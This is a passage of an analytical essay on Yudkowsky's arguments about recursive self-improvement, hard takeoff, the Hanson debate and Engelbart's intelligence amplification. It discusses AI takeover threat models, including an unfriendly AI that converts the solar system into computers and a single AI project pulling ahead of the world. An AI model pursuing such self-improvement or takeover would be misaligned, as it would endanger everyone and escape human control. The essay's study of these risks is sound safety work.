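| Can start work as soon as it is ready | Needs two decades or so to grow up and learn | Training takes weeks or months |

Copying is useful because a programmer, or the AI itself, can try a risky change on a copy, test it, and delete the copy if it fails. It would be wrong to treat people this way, and the harm from a failed brain operation may be permanent.

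The first two rows have held up badly. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to require an enormous amount of brilliant programming, and he rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Today's AI came mostly from fairly simple principles, a lot of hardware and a lot of data. An AI editing its own network directly is therefore somewhat like a brain surgeon, because it can make a change but can't easily tell what the change will do. It still has the other three advantages, and with enough copies and enough speed, trial and error can achieve a lot. His mistake about design matters little for predicting which route would be faster, but it matters more for safety.

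### From a goal to a danger

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky doubted that it matters whether an adult mind started out as "a baby human or a baby AI". Even if minds of human origin would be nicer, he didn't think humanity was in a position to insist on them. He argued that supporters of uploading would be wrong to sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

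*Creating Friendly AI* was Yudkowsky's first long attempt to specify what a safe AI would require, including that it stay friendly however intelligent it became. Comparing AI with human psychology, he treats selfishness and the convenient false beliefs he had discussed in *Algernon's Law* as evolved traits. An AI need not have either flaw, whereas someone who enhanced or uploaded their own brain would start with both. This is Vinge's worry about minds "based on fang and talon", and it is a valid point in favour of AI.

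But a mind without selfishness is not necessarily kind. Yudkowsky discussed a scenario in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone without malice or ambition. He noted that everyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly, because people have complicated mental machinery for making such judgements. Programmers would somehow have to give an AI that machinery or a full understanding of it, while an uploaded person would already have the machinery. In 2001 he was still hopeful, and he warned readers against giving up too early on combining the advantages of both.

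Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008. He recalled believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. In 2000 he began working on an AI's values, at first only in case there was no objective morality for it to discover. Over the next two years he repeatedly conceded that things might go wrong, but he did not admit that he had been mistaken, and each time he found new reasons for the same plan. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" he dated the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realized what they would have done if they had worked.

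The earlier documents support this account, although people tend to tidy up their own conversions when they describe them. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky wanted AI as soon as possible and was willing to dodge the law to get it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he describes himself in those years as an accelerationist who had not yet recognized that "AI alignment didn't come free". By the end of 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he considered an unfriendly AI the default result of a hard takeoff.

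### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky's earlier reason for preferring AI, that it could save the world from nanotechnology if it came soon enough, was no longer sufficient after 2002. If AI was itself a threat to human survival, enhancing people first might be safer. Yudkowsky (2006) considered this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in an Oxford University Press collection in 2008. It replaced *Creating Friendly AI* as his standard introduction to the subject, and he asked people to redirect their links to it.

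In the part headed *AI versus human intelligence enhancement*, he asks first whether enhancement could come before AI and only then whether that would be desirable, so as not to get attached to an option that doesn't exist. He takes a deliberately extreme case, in which someone scans a human being into a computer, neuron by neuron, and upgrades the scan until it is superintelligent. His argument against this happening first goes as follows:

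1. A faithful simulation has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself has.
2. Scanning in enough detail would probably require advanced nanotechnology, which could also build a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains together.
3. Before anyone could scan a whole brain this well, researchers would have spent some years looking at neural circuits in great detail.
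4. Making the simulated person more intelligent requires an excellent understanding of how the brain produces intelligence.
5. So by the time anyone could do all this, there would be far more computing power than an AI needs, and probably far better cognitive science. Somebody would already have built an AI.

The second step is the weakest, since Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that improved ordinary imaging, such as electron microscopy, might be enough. The fourth step also has a gap, because anyone could run an upload faster, or make thousands of copies of it, without understanding how it thinks. The conclusion can still hold despite both problems, because partial success at emulating brains would help people building AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the principles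 of the brain, and full brain emulation. A project aimed at full emulation could easily produce the second kind on the way.

Yudkowsky then compared the problem to aviation. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, he argued, but easier than modifying a living bird in stages until it is as big and fast as a 747, without killing it or making it miserable along the way. He thought it would make more sense to build the aircraft and then, metaphorically, have the aircraft upgrade the bird. Starting with a bird would still require learning aerodynamics. This answers Vinge's claim that augmentation would be the easier approach.

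Yudkowsky had a different objection to less extreme methods. He distinguished raising an average person to an IQ of 140 from taking a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range. If a technique couldn't do the second, he argued, the same time and money might be better spent on finding an extremely smart person and giving them the problem. But extremely smart people are rare and most already have other work, so a technique that produced thousands more of them could matter a great deal even if none was smarter than Einstein. Yudkowsky himself had hoped in 1996 that thousands of scientists could have their rationalizing switched off.

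He also expected biological enhancement to be slow, partly because regulators would refuse to approve experiments on people. Even a genius takes years to learn a field, and he cited research that put the minimum for outstanding work at about ten years. Mozart was composing as a small child, but by Yudkowsky's reckoning he didn't write outstanding symphonies until he was about seventeen. An enhanced child would need this time too. These reasons are his most ordinary and perhaps his strongest, since they hold however well the science goes.

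### Human values as a head start

The 747 comparison is about what is easier to build. It leaves out what a new mind would want, because an aircraft goes where its pilot steers it. Enhancing humans has the advantage on this point, since an enhanced human starts out with human values, while an AI has only the values its makers manage to put in.

Yudkowsky conceded that a nice human starts with "all the immense moral, ethical, and architectural complexity" that friendliness involves. But he did not think this settled the matter, because those values might not survive the upgrade. Changing the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia, and the further a brain moves from its natural design, the greater the danger of insanity. An insane or evil person who was substantially smarter than any unenhanced human would also be a global catastrophic risk, partly because such a person might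 build a self-improving AI. Engineers could instead design an AI from the start for stable self-improvement, with safety margins that evolution never gave the brain. He warned readers not to assume that everything "that squishes is your friend", or that machines are enemies.

But this compares a badly altered human with a well-designed AI. He wrote that people would have to understand intelligence before they could hope to build AI safely. AI advanced without that understanding, and long before anyone knew how to enhance a person beyond the natural human range. He was right that AI would come first, but engineers cannot give a network the safety margins he described if they don't understand how it works. The risks to an enhanced person's sanity are as real as he thought, but the advantage he expected AI to have has mostly not appeared.

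Smaller steps may also be safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises the possibility that brain emulations would be faster and more numerous than people without being much better thinkers. The transition might then be slower and easier to control, and the gap in ability between the emulations and a later AI could be smaller. But a slow transition also makes it more likely that many groups end up with powerful minds at once, and the world would have to get through a second transition when AI arrived. Modestly enhancing living people has similar advantages, but also leaves the transition to AI still to come.

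Yudkowsky was less sure of his choice than his 747 analogy suggests. He did "not assign strong confidence" to the claim that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans. If an augmentation technique proved easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter, he wrote, "I may switch jobs." He said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented people built a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

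Yudkowsky refused to wait for enhanced people. He reasoned that working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm if AI was much harder than enhancement, and that waiting could be fatal if AI was easier. Deliberately holding off would help only in a narrow range of cases. This is a good argument for working on the safety of AI, but it supports building AI only if safety work can't be separated from building it, or if other people are going to build it anyway.

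By 2006 Yudkowsky called smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face" and also the way out of every other risk. He still expected people to reach it through AI. Anyone who wanted enhanced humans to come first would have to speed up enhancement, because it would be difficult to convince him to slow down on AI. He thought that stopping a technology altogether tends to require everyone's agreement, which he considered impossible to get. Since 2022 he has proposed a worldwide halt to AI, together with human enhancement.

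## The 2008 argument about recursion, and why human minds have not exploded

People have been inventing better ways to think for thousands of years, and each invention has made others easier. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that this had not started Good's feedback loop because people improve their knowledge and their tools, but not the brain that does the improving.

He made this argument in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the later title of his June 2008 essay *Optimization and the Singularity*. The essay distinguishes the "meta level", which does the improving, from the "object level", which is improved. For most of Earth's history, natural selection was the meta level and living things were the object level. A cat is far more complicated than the procedure "mutate, recombine, reproduce", but cats don't change the procedure. Yudkowsky counted only a few exceptions, such as DNA,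 cells and sex, which changed how selection works. Biologists organize the history of life around these exceptions.

Yudkowsky argued that human thought has the same structure. One discovery leads to another, but the brain runs unchanged in the background as a "protected interpreter". (In programming, an interpreter is a program that carries out other programs.) A physicist has the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers had. Yudkowsky granted that writing and science were powerful enough to shape history, but he thought their effect on the brain was shallow. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not make the discoverer's brain follow the rule. He suggested that the scientific method matters less than the brain that uses it, since explaining the method to chimpanzees would not make them scientists.

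On 1 December, during the debate with Hanson, he divided the process into five levels.

| Level | Example | Have people redesigned it? |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which built the brain | No |
| Cognitive | The brain's circuitry | No |
| Metaknowledge | The scientific method | Yes |
| Knowledge | The theory of gravity | Yes |
| Object | A bridge | Yes |

An AI could connect the bottom of this table to the top. Suppose someone asks it to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such a method itself and can install the new one. The improved memory then helps it with all its work, including further improvements to the method.

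Hal Finney, who wrote software for a living, asked how the AI would know that the new method was better. The method might store memories well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could weigh these tradeoffs. Without that insight, he conceded, human programmers would probably do most of the work of improving it.

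### Is only the brain special?

Some readers denied that the brain had stayed the same. One pointed out that adults grow new brain cells, and that blind people who read Braille devote more of their brains to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the brain's rules for adapting had stayed constant, and that these rules produce the rewiring. Another reader, Tim Tyler, argued that brains had been designing brains for millions of years, because people choose their mates. But as Yudkowsky said, choosing mates puts more pressure on some traits without giving evolution any foresight. For example, people don't choose a mate for a slightly altered visual cortex because it would make a later mutation useful.

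Hanson objected more persuasively that many innovations let people change things they previously had to accept, and that each one helps everything else grow. Such innovations have very rarely changed the overall rate of growth, he added, and he asked why only changes to the mind's architecture should be called "recursive". Yudkowsky replied that a mind rewriting its own machinery would be an unprecedented feedback loop, so past trends could not be used to predict its effects. Hanson thought this only restated their disagreement, which was about how similar the new loop was to the old ones.

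Yudkowsky is right that a mind redesigning itself would be new. People have never redesigned their own brains, and inventing agriculture is a different kind of act. But that doesn't show the effect would be large, and for that he needed to say something about quantities.

### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky returned to the multiplication factor *k* in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November 2008, with the first nuclear reactor as his example. Enrico Fermi's team had finished building it by 2 December 1942, stacking 57 layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of atoms they split.

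Fermi had his team pull out a neutron-absorbing control rod in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, enough for a 16,000-fold increase. *k* was only 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the radiation would have levelled off again.

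The same arithmetic applies to a mind that improves itself. Suppose that a first improvement of size *g* causes a further improvement *kg*, which causes another of *k*²*g*, and so on. Call the total *T*:

*T* = *g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + *k*³*g* + …

Multiplying everything by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *T* − *kT* = *g*. When *k* is below 1, it follows that

*T* = *g* / (1 − *k*).

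This is also why the radiation in Fermi's pile levelled off where it did. The uranium emitted spontaneous neutrons at a low, steady rate, which corresponds to *g*, and pulling out the rod raised *k* and therefore the total.

For a case below 1, Yudkowsky used an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Running it on its own code ordinarily helps only once, because the faster compiler makes the same changes to any program as the slow one did. But suppose the compiler always runs out of time before finding every improvement, so that a faster version finds more. If it becomes 20 percent faster and can therefore do 20 percent more optimizing, its total gain goes from 20 percent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25. In the formula, *g* is 20 percent, *k* is 0.2, and the limit is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent.

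Above 1 the series has no limit. If the first improvement is only 1 percent but *k* is 1.2, the total reaches about 26 percent after ten rounds and 187 percent after twenty. With *k* at 0.8, the same first improvement would never lead to more than 5 percent. (The formula adds the gains instead of compounding them. Chalmers's example, with *k* at one half, therefore comes to 20 percent here and to 21 percent with compounding.)

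Whether *k* is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters a great deal in the very long run, but not much before then. After a thousand rounds, a process with *k* at 1.0006 has gained about 1,370 times its first improvement, and one with *k* at 0.9994 has gained about 750 times. The gains at 0.9994 eventually level off, but only at a total of about 1,667 times the first improvement.

*k* alone also doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a technical report for MIRI, pointed out that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving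 AI to resemble this faster reaction, because it could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Enhanced people would resemble the slow case. In the comments on the 1 December post, a reader suggested that scientists would learn which genes affect the brain, and that even a 5 percent gain per generation would compound. Yudkowsky thought that raising a whole generation to an average IQ of 140 might change society almost inconceivably. But he didn't consider it an intelligence explosion, because the returns would be fairly slow even before counting the eighteen years each generation takes. He agreed that this would probably be humanity's path if computers weren't going to overtake it "long before another ten cycles of the flesh". Ten generations at 5 percent would produce a gain of 63 percent in roughly two centuries.

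The comparison with a reactor has limits, which Yudkowsky partly acknowledged. Uranium bricks are all alike, but nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so *k* could only be a rough average over many different improvements. A reader named Tyrrell objected that Fermi could use a well-tested theory to predict what would happen between layers 56 and 57, while Yudkowsky had no such theory of minds. In 2013 Yudkowsky agreed that nobody knew enough to make "Fermi-style verdicts" about AI, though he still hoped to settle whether *k* would be above or below 1.

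Eurisko was the best evidence available in 2008 about programs that could revise themselves. It could rewrite its rules of thumb, including the rules for rewriting rules, and Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either evolution or human beings, but it still ran out of useful changes. He concluded that a program also has to be good at finding improvements, and that Eurisko had searched mostly blindly. So the ability to rewrite oneself is not enough to bring *k* above 1, and it would not be enough for people who could edit their own brains without understanding them.

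### Three growth laws

Yudkowsky's simplest picture of recursion was a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received rises in a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the returns compound. Let *I* stand for intelligence, on the generous assumption that one number can measure it, and let *c* be a constant. Then three possible laws are:

- **Constant improvement:** d*I*/d*t* = *c*. Something outside the mind improves it at a steady rate, and growth is a straight line.
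- **Improvement proportional to intelligence:** d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. A mind twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential.
- **Improvement more than proportional to intelligence:** d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^(1+*e*), with *e* above zero. A mind twice as intelligent improves more than twice as fast.

If *I* starts at 1, the solution of the last equation is *I* = (1 − *ect*)^(−1/*e*). When *t* reaches 1/(*ec*), the bracket reaches zero and *I* becomes infinite. The table sets *c* at 0.1 per year and includes a negative value of *e*, for which improvement rises with intelligence but less than proportionally. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

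| Law | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 50 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 | Grows forever in a straight line |
| *e* = −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.1 | 12 | Grows forever, more slowly than an exponential |
| Proportional (*e* = 0) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 | Grows forever, exponentially |
| *e* = 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 1,024 | Infinite after 100 years |
| *e* = 1 | 2 | 10 | – | Infinite after 10 years |

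As with the doubling series of 1996, the infinities only mean that growth accelerates until the law stops applying. With *e* at 0.1, the law is almost indistinguishable from ordinary exponential growth for nine years, so someone with a decade of slightly noisy data could easily mistake one for the other.

Yudkowsky didn't think that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but he drew a strong qualitative conclusion from them. Natural selection, working at a constant rate, had improved brains steadily or somewhat faster. Brains that stayed the same had then improved technology exponentially or somewhat faster. If that technology now went into improving the brain, he argued, progress should "either flatline or blow up". Slow, steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". He made the case for blowing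 up the next day in *Hard Takeoff*.

Phil Goetz, a reader, called this the most important and controversial claim in the post. He thought it was convincing only if nothing in the process held growth back. He argued that people who work on a single problem, such as making faster chips, need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, and that an AI working on itself might too. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible limit on growth that the AI could not simply remove. He thought human growth suffers from bureaucracy and bad incentives, which a single AI would not have. Goetz answered that diminishing returns are powerful and that nobody can judge their effect without calculating it. He said anyone who calls a FOOM almost inevitable should produce equations with specific numbers.

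Goetz had the better of this exchange, as the second row of the table shows. With *e* at −0.5, growth never levels off and never explodes. Each year's gain is slightly larger than the last, so *k* stays just above 1 and gradually approaches it. Every value of *e* between −1 and 0 gives this kind of growth. If *k* changes because the mind gets better at making improvements while the improvements get harder to find, the keyhole is much wider than if *k* is a fixed number that has to equal 1 by luck.

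In 2013 Yudkowsky still expected minds either to get stuck or to break through, but he described the alternatives more fully. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Better AI brings tiny returns, and attempts to improve people with genetics, drugs, implants or clones of Einstein also fail, because most intelligence is impossible or too expensive to reproduce. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round of improvement is quick.

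The history of technology contains evidence for different views. The computing power a chess program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. But Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue while running on about a fifth of the computing power that Yudkowsky gives for Deep Blue, because its programmers had better methods. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that researchers should look for the causes behind each curve before extrapolating any of them.

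### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting large returns was the evolution of the human brain. When people suggested that each small gain in intelligence might need exponentially more work, he replied that evolution had not needed it. In 2013 he put the gap between *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of ours, and *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years, and the gap between *Homo erectus* and modern humans at 1.8 million. If returns had been falling steeply, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

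Humans also seem to have gained a great deal of ability from relatively small physical changes. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and nearly the same basic layout. It doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes, even though people can build things that no number of chimpanzees could. Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference was in the wiring. An organ's size can evolve quickly, so if simply enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had produced a human one, the change would probably have taken much less time.

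Evolution produced all this very inefficiently. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 it takes about 768 generations to do so. Evolution also can't plan. It has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless. Yudkowsky argued that if such a process could get from an ape's brain to a human one without getting stuck, engineers who can hold a whole design in mind should be able to go further.

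This is a good argument against the claim that intelligence always gets exponentially harder to improve, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, where there is no evolutionary record.

### Why growing brains might mean rising returns

It is tempting to compare human and chimpanzee brains and try to calculate how much intelligence each extra gram buys. Yudkowsky thought this was a mistake, because the wiring changed at the same time. He drew a different conclusion from the growth:

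1. A body has a limited amount of energy. Evolution tends to divide it so that a little more would do about as much for reproduction in the brain as in, say, the immune system.
2. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 percent.
3. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, the body would do better to spend the savings elsewhere, and the brain would shrink.
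4. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. So better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worth having.

Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total. In *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky offered this interpretation of brain growth as a sample of what would be new to readers. It is clever, and it does count against sharply diminishing returns during that period. But as Yudkowsky admitted, we can infer very little from it about how much smarter a larger brain would be.

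### Where the inference could fail

The fourth step assumes that better wiring made the brain grow, but better food could also have done it. If our ancestors found a richer diet, energy became easier to get and they could support larger brains even if the returns on brain tissue had not changed. In 2008, a reader mentioned a theory that meat and seafood removed a limit on brain size.

The argument also measures returns in offspring, while a self-improving mind needs returns in problem-solving, and the two can differ. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the most intelligent human, had one child. Our ancestors also competed largly with one another, so a small lead could be very valuable without solving any new problem. If everyone wants the wittiest mate, for example, being slightly wittier than one's rivals may bring many more children. Yudkowsky conceded that to whatever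 extent this happened, it exaggerates the returns, since an AI working out a protein's structure gets no such benefit from being only slightly better.

Brains also seem to have stopped growing, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Difficult births could explain a limit, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive. Yudkowsky accepted that there had been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolution, which fits returns levelling off at least as well as returns continuing to rise.

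Steady progress over time is evidence against diminishing returns only if selection pressure did not increase. Once hominids began to compete mainly by outwitting each other, selection may have concentrated on brains. If the pressure on brains became a thousand times stronger, equal progress per million years would mean much less progress per unit of selection, which is the kind of diminishing returns Yudkowsky was denying.

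In 2008 Yudkowsky had mostly treated the selection pressure on brains as constant. In 2013 he considered it almost certain that selection had become more focused on brains, and gave two replies to the objection. First, he argued that complex machinery has to evolve in order, because a gene that helps only in the presence of another gene can't spread until the other is common. Extra pressure can't shorten this sequence very much, and our brains do look like modified ape brains, not new organs. Second, he argued that each helpful mutation must have kept a sizeable benefit. If the advantage had fallen from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, a mutation would have taken ten times as long to spread and had a tenth of the chance of spreading at all, so evolution would nearly have stopped. The second reply is correct about benefits to reproduction, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because competition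 can keep those benefits high while the gains in ability shrink.

**Cultural accumulation.** People have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but no single human brain invented them. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and language and writing let us build on what others learned. The more of our success we credit to numbers and shared knowledge, the less we can credit to better brains. And if learning to share knowledge was a threshold that a species crosses only once, AI can't repeat the gain.

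Yudkowsky went back and forth on this argument. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual intelligence must matter too. Perhaps humans have barely crossed the threshold, since AIs could copy skills perfectly or duplicate an Einstein and we can't. But the first 1 percent of sharing might bring most of the benefit. In the end he was willing to believe that humans had crossed some one-time thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical" that none remained. This view is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what seems likely, and the fossil record can't settle it. Any remaining thresholds may also be much harder to cross.

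**Observer selection.** Intelligence may evolve on only one planet in a vast number, and only on such planets will anyone be around to ask how hard it was. Our history could therefore make a nearly impossible event look easy. To address this problem, Yudkowsky relied on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and every lock usually takes ten hours or more, a few people will succeed by luck. In their records, the hardest lock will have taken about as long as the others. Evolution's hardest steps should likewise be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history. The last few million years are too short to contain one, so the route from apes to humans was probably about as easy as it looks. Any nearly impossible step came earlier, perhaps with the first complex cells.

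This reply addresses the strongest form of the worry but not a milder one that Goetz had raised in 2008. Conditions may by luck have favoured intelligence for a while in one lineage, and we descend from it. The speed of our evolution would then be weak evidence of how steadily intelligence can be improved in general.

Yudkowsky also reasoned from evolution to engineering. He said he would be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach human level, because the second part took evolution much less time than the first. He compared human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake. But engineers need not follow evolution's order. Chess programs beat people without first acquiring an ape's other abilities, and he allowed that such a route could produce a different curve.

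### Bigger, faster or more

Suppose someone has a fixed amount of computing power to spend on thought. They could use it for more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranked these informally:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky knew least about the role of brain size. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. Von Neumann did not need a brain twice the normal size, so large differences in ability can occur without large differences in volume. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to enhance people, but it leaves open what made von Neumann different.

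Yudkowsky's argument about speed started from the fact that some discoveries can't begin until others are finished. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, while computers can do billions. But astronomers who thought faster would still have to wait for telescope time. He noted that telescopes and particle accelerators run through the night while most laboratories close so that people can sleep, and inferred that thinking is the bottleneck in most fields. The inference is somewhat hasty, because an experiment may continue overnight in an empty laboratory.

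Yudkowsky used a chess game as evidence of how much the number of brains matters. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move, and won after four months. One excellent brain had beaten thousands that could communicate only in words. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions during the game, and agreed that this weakened the evidence substantially.

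Yudkowsky found stronger evidence in science as a whole. The number of scientists and papers has grown enormously, but he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If so, adding researchers produces very little extra progress. He mostly blamed bureaucracy and the way people work in groups, while noting that this kind of sociology was not his field. But science may also be getting harder, in which case a much larger research effort by AIs would face the same problem. His evidence that adding researchers helps little is therefore also evidence for the diminishing returns he doubted elsewhere.

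His ranking gives some support to enhancing people, since it implies that a few much better minds are worth more than many additional ordinary ones. It also fits Yudkowsky's view that without smarter people, superhuman AI or anything else that improved thinking itself, technological change from 2000 to 2100 might be about as great as in the previous century.

### One project or a whole economy

The opening posts of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky cover Hanson's other main objection, that one small team was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's team had several of the big insights early but did not come close to taking over anything.

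Hanson then listed the conditions that let one competitor get far ahead, including a few crucial design choices and advantages that build on earlier wins. The most important condition working against such a lead was leaky information. Early life seems to have eliminated every rival form, but farming and industry spread widely, which he thought was mainly because people could copy them. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output makes the competitor itself more capable. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure what the term meant, and did not see why AIs should gain more from past successes than teams of people with tools do.

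Yudkowsky later attributed the difference to whether others can copy an advance. China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3, because China could easily import knowledge that others had produced. Hominids kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not import hominid genes. An AI's improvements might be similarly hard to copy if each project's code is too different for others to use or if the project keeps its work secret, but they might spread as knowledge does if AIs resemble one another and their owners earn more by selling an improvement than by hoarding it.

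Very fast growth would favour a single winner in either case. A rival who is a week behind has no chance to catch up if the leader becomes superintelligent within that week. But the claim that the explosion would be local then depends on the claim that it would be fast, and the evidence for that was the brain's evolution and an informal argument about feedback. In 2008 Yudkowsky also expected the first burst of improvement to stay inside a machine because nobody would be able to modify human brains until a superintelligent AI already existed.

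Hanson distrusted this method because he thought people should test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. He preferred to extrapolate from past transitions, such as farming and industry, which had each changed the rate of growth. Yudkowsky answered that those rates came from unmodified human brains and could not be expected to hold once the brains changed. He added that people who rely on historical comparisons choose different ones and get different answers. This is true, but he acknowledged that different people also find different causal models obvious. Neither had a measurement of *k* for any mind that could redesign itself, and they ended the debate without agreeing.

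## Engelbart and the attempt to make people smarter with computers

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky could study one serious attempt to get compounding gains from tools, though they had no self-improving mind to study. Douglas Engelbart proposed it in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report to the US Air Force from the Stanford Research Institute in California. He aimed to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He hoped they would solve problems faster and also solve some that had seemed insoluble.

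Engelbart thought it unlikely that intelligence was what held people back, since their abilities also depend on their tools, language and methods, and on their training in using them. Someone who grew up without cars or libraries may have an excellent brain and still be unable to drive through traffic or request a book. Engelbart was willing to call his goal "intelligence amplification", but he meant making the person and the tools more intelligent together, without changing the brain.

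Engelbart's simplest example was a writing machine. In 1962, moving a paragraph meant typing it again. He imagined a pencil-like reader that a writer could sweep over a typed line, and the machine would retype the line wherever the writer wanted. Writers could then quickly assemble new drafts from old ones. He expected one such change to lead to others. A writer who can easily revise notes can keep more elaborate notes, and then use them to try more complicated ways of working.

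Other examples went much further. An architect designs a house on a three-foot screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In a fictional demonstration, a researcher called Joe has a clerk that finds inconsistencies in his arguments and comes up with names and definitions for his new concepts. Joe's clerk does some of the thinking, and in 1962 nobody knew how to make a computer do that.

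Engelbart planned to go for the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programmers. It is fairly easy to tell whether a program works, and because a program's meaning is unambiguous, a computer can help with it more easily than with ordinary prose. His laboratory would also need a lot of programming, so better tools for programmers would speed up the research itself. He called this loop, which is like Good's but with tools in place of brains, the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan.

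Engelbart got to try his ideas in a laboratory where one shared computer served twelve display workstations at once, as *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes. In December 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

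### The UberTool challenge

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, to show what such a loop would have to achieve. In the opening posts of his debate with Yudkowsky, he says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes a set of tools aid one another in a circle and improve quickly together for a while, but these "storms" usually die out. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

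Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that claims to have found the next set of tools that can rapidly improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements private and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Engelbart was the nearest real case because he understood the potential of a new and very general technology years before most people did, and led a skilled team working on tools for making tools. He never aimed to dominate anything, and his tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that letting the team travel forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference, and he asked why anyone should expect more of a small team of AI minds.

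This challenge is fair because Engelbart had the feedback loop that Good's argument requires, and it produced very good ideas that other people developed over the following decades.

### Why the mouse was not enough

In reply, Yudkowsky argued in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (26 November 2008) that Engelbart's tools left most of the work of thinking untouched. For example, people can choose to say the word "apple", but they can't observe how their brains picture an apple upside down. Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart, like AI researchers of the time, had mistaken the visible part of thought, the handling of words and symbols, for most of it. He admitted that he was inferring much of Engelbart's view from a single paper.

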